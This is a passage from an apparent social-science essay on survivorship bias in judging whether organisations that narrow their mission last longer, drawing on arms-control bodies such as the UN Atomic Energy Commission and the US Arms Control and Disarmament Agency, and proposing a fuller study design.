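Every organisation in the table lasted long enough to build up a record, which makes the table a poor sample for judging what helps organisations last. For example, governments might set up 20 organisations, of which 16 narrow their task and four refuse to. If each has an even chance of surviving, on average ten will survive, and eight of those will have narrowed their task. Someone who looked only at the survivors might conclude that narrowing helped them survive, although in this example it made no difference.

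Social scientists call this mistake selection on the dependent variable, which means choosing cases by the outcome one wants to explain. *Movement Emergence and Success* discusses it in research on protest, where scholars have mostly studied movements that got going. Of 20 communities facing risky projects, only one produced a movement. A researcher who had studied only that community would have thought that danger reliably leads to protest. Gamson's sample is less vulnerable to this mistake because it includes 22 groups that collapsed, though it could not include groups that left no historical record.

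A few bodies that closed help to fill the gap. The United Nations Atomic Energy Commission kept abolition as its aim, made no progress, and was dissolved by the General Assembly in 1952. Its refusal to narrow may have led to its closure, though the Cold War might have defeated a more modest plan too. The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency did narrow its work to partial limits, but Congress still abolished it, moving its work into the State Department in 1999. The parties to the nuclear ban treaty have not narrowed their demand and still meet, though without any nuclear-armed state. Some bodies that narrowed have therefore lasted and others have closed, as have some that refused, and there are too few cases to tell which path is safer.

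Survival is easier to assess than whether people would be safer if a body had refused to narrow its focus, and history offers few comparisons. If American negotiators in 1972 had insisted on limiting warheads as well as launchers, they might have prevented the build-up that followed, or they might have ended up with no agreement and no promise by the United States and the Soviet Union to leave each other's satellites alone.

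A better study would cover every body that governments founded after a public alarm, including those that soon closed, and track changes in each one's task, budget and language. Peters and Hogwood's count of organisations would be a useful starting point because it includes both foundings and closures. Researchers would then have to add data on how the purposes of surviving organisations changed, and find a separate measure of whether each danger fell.
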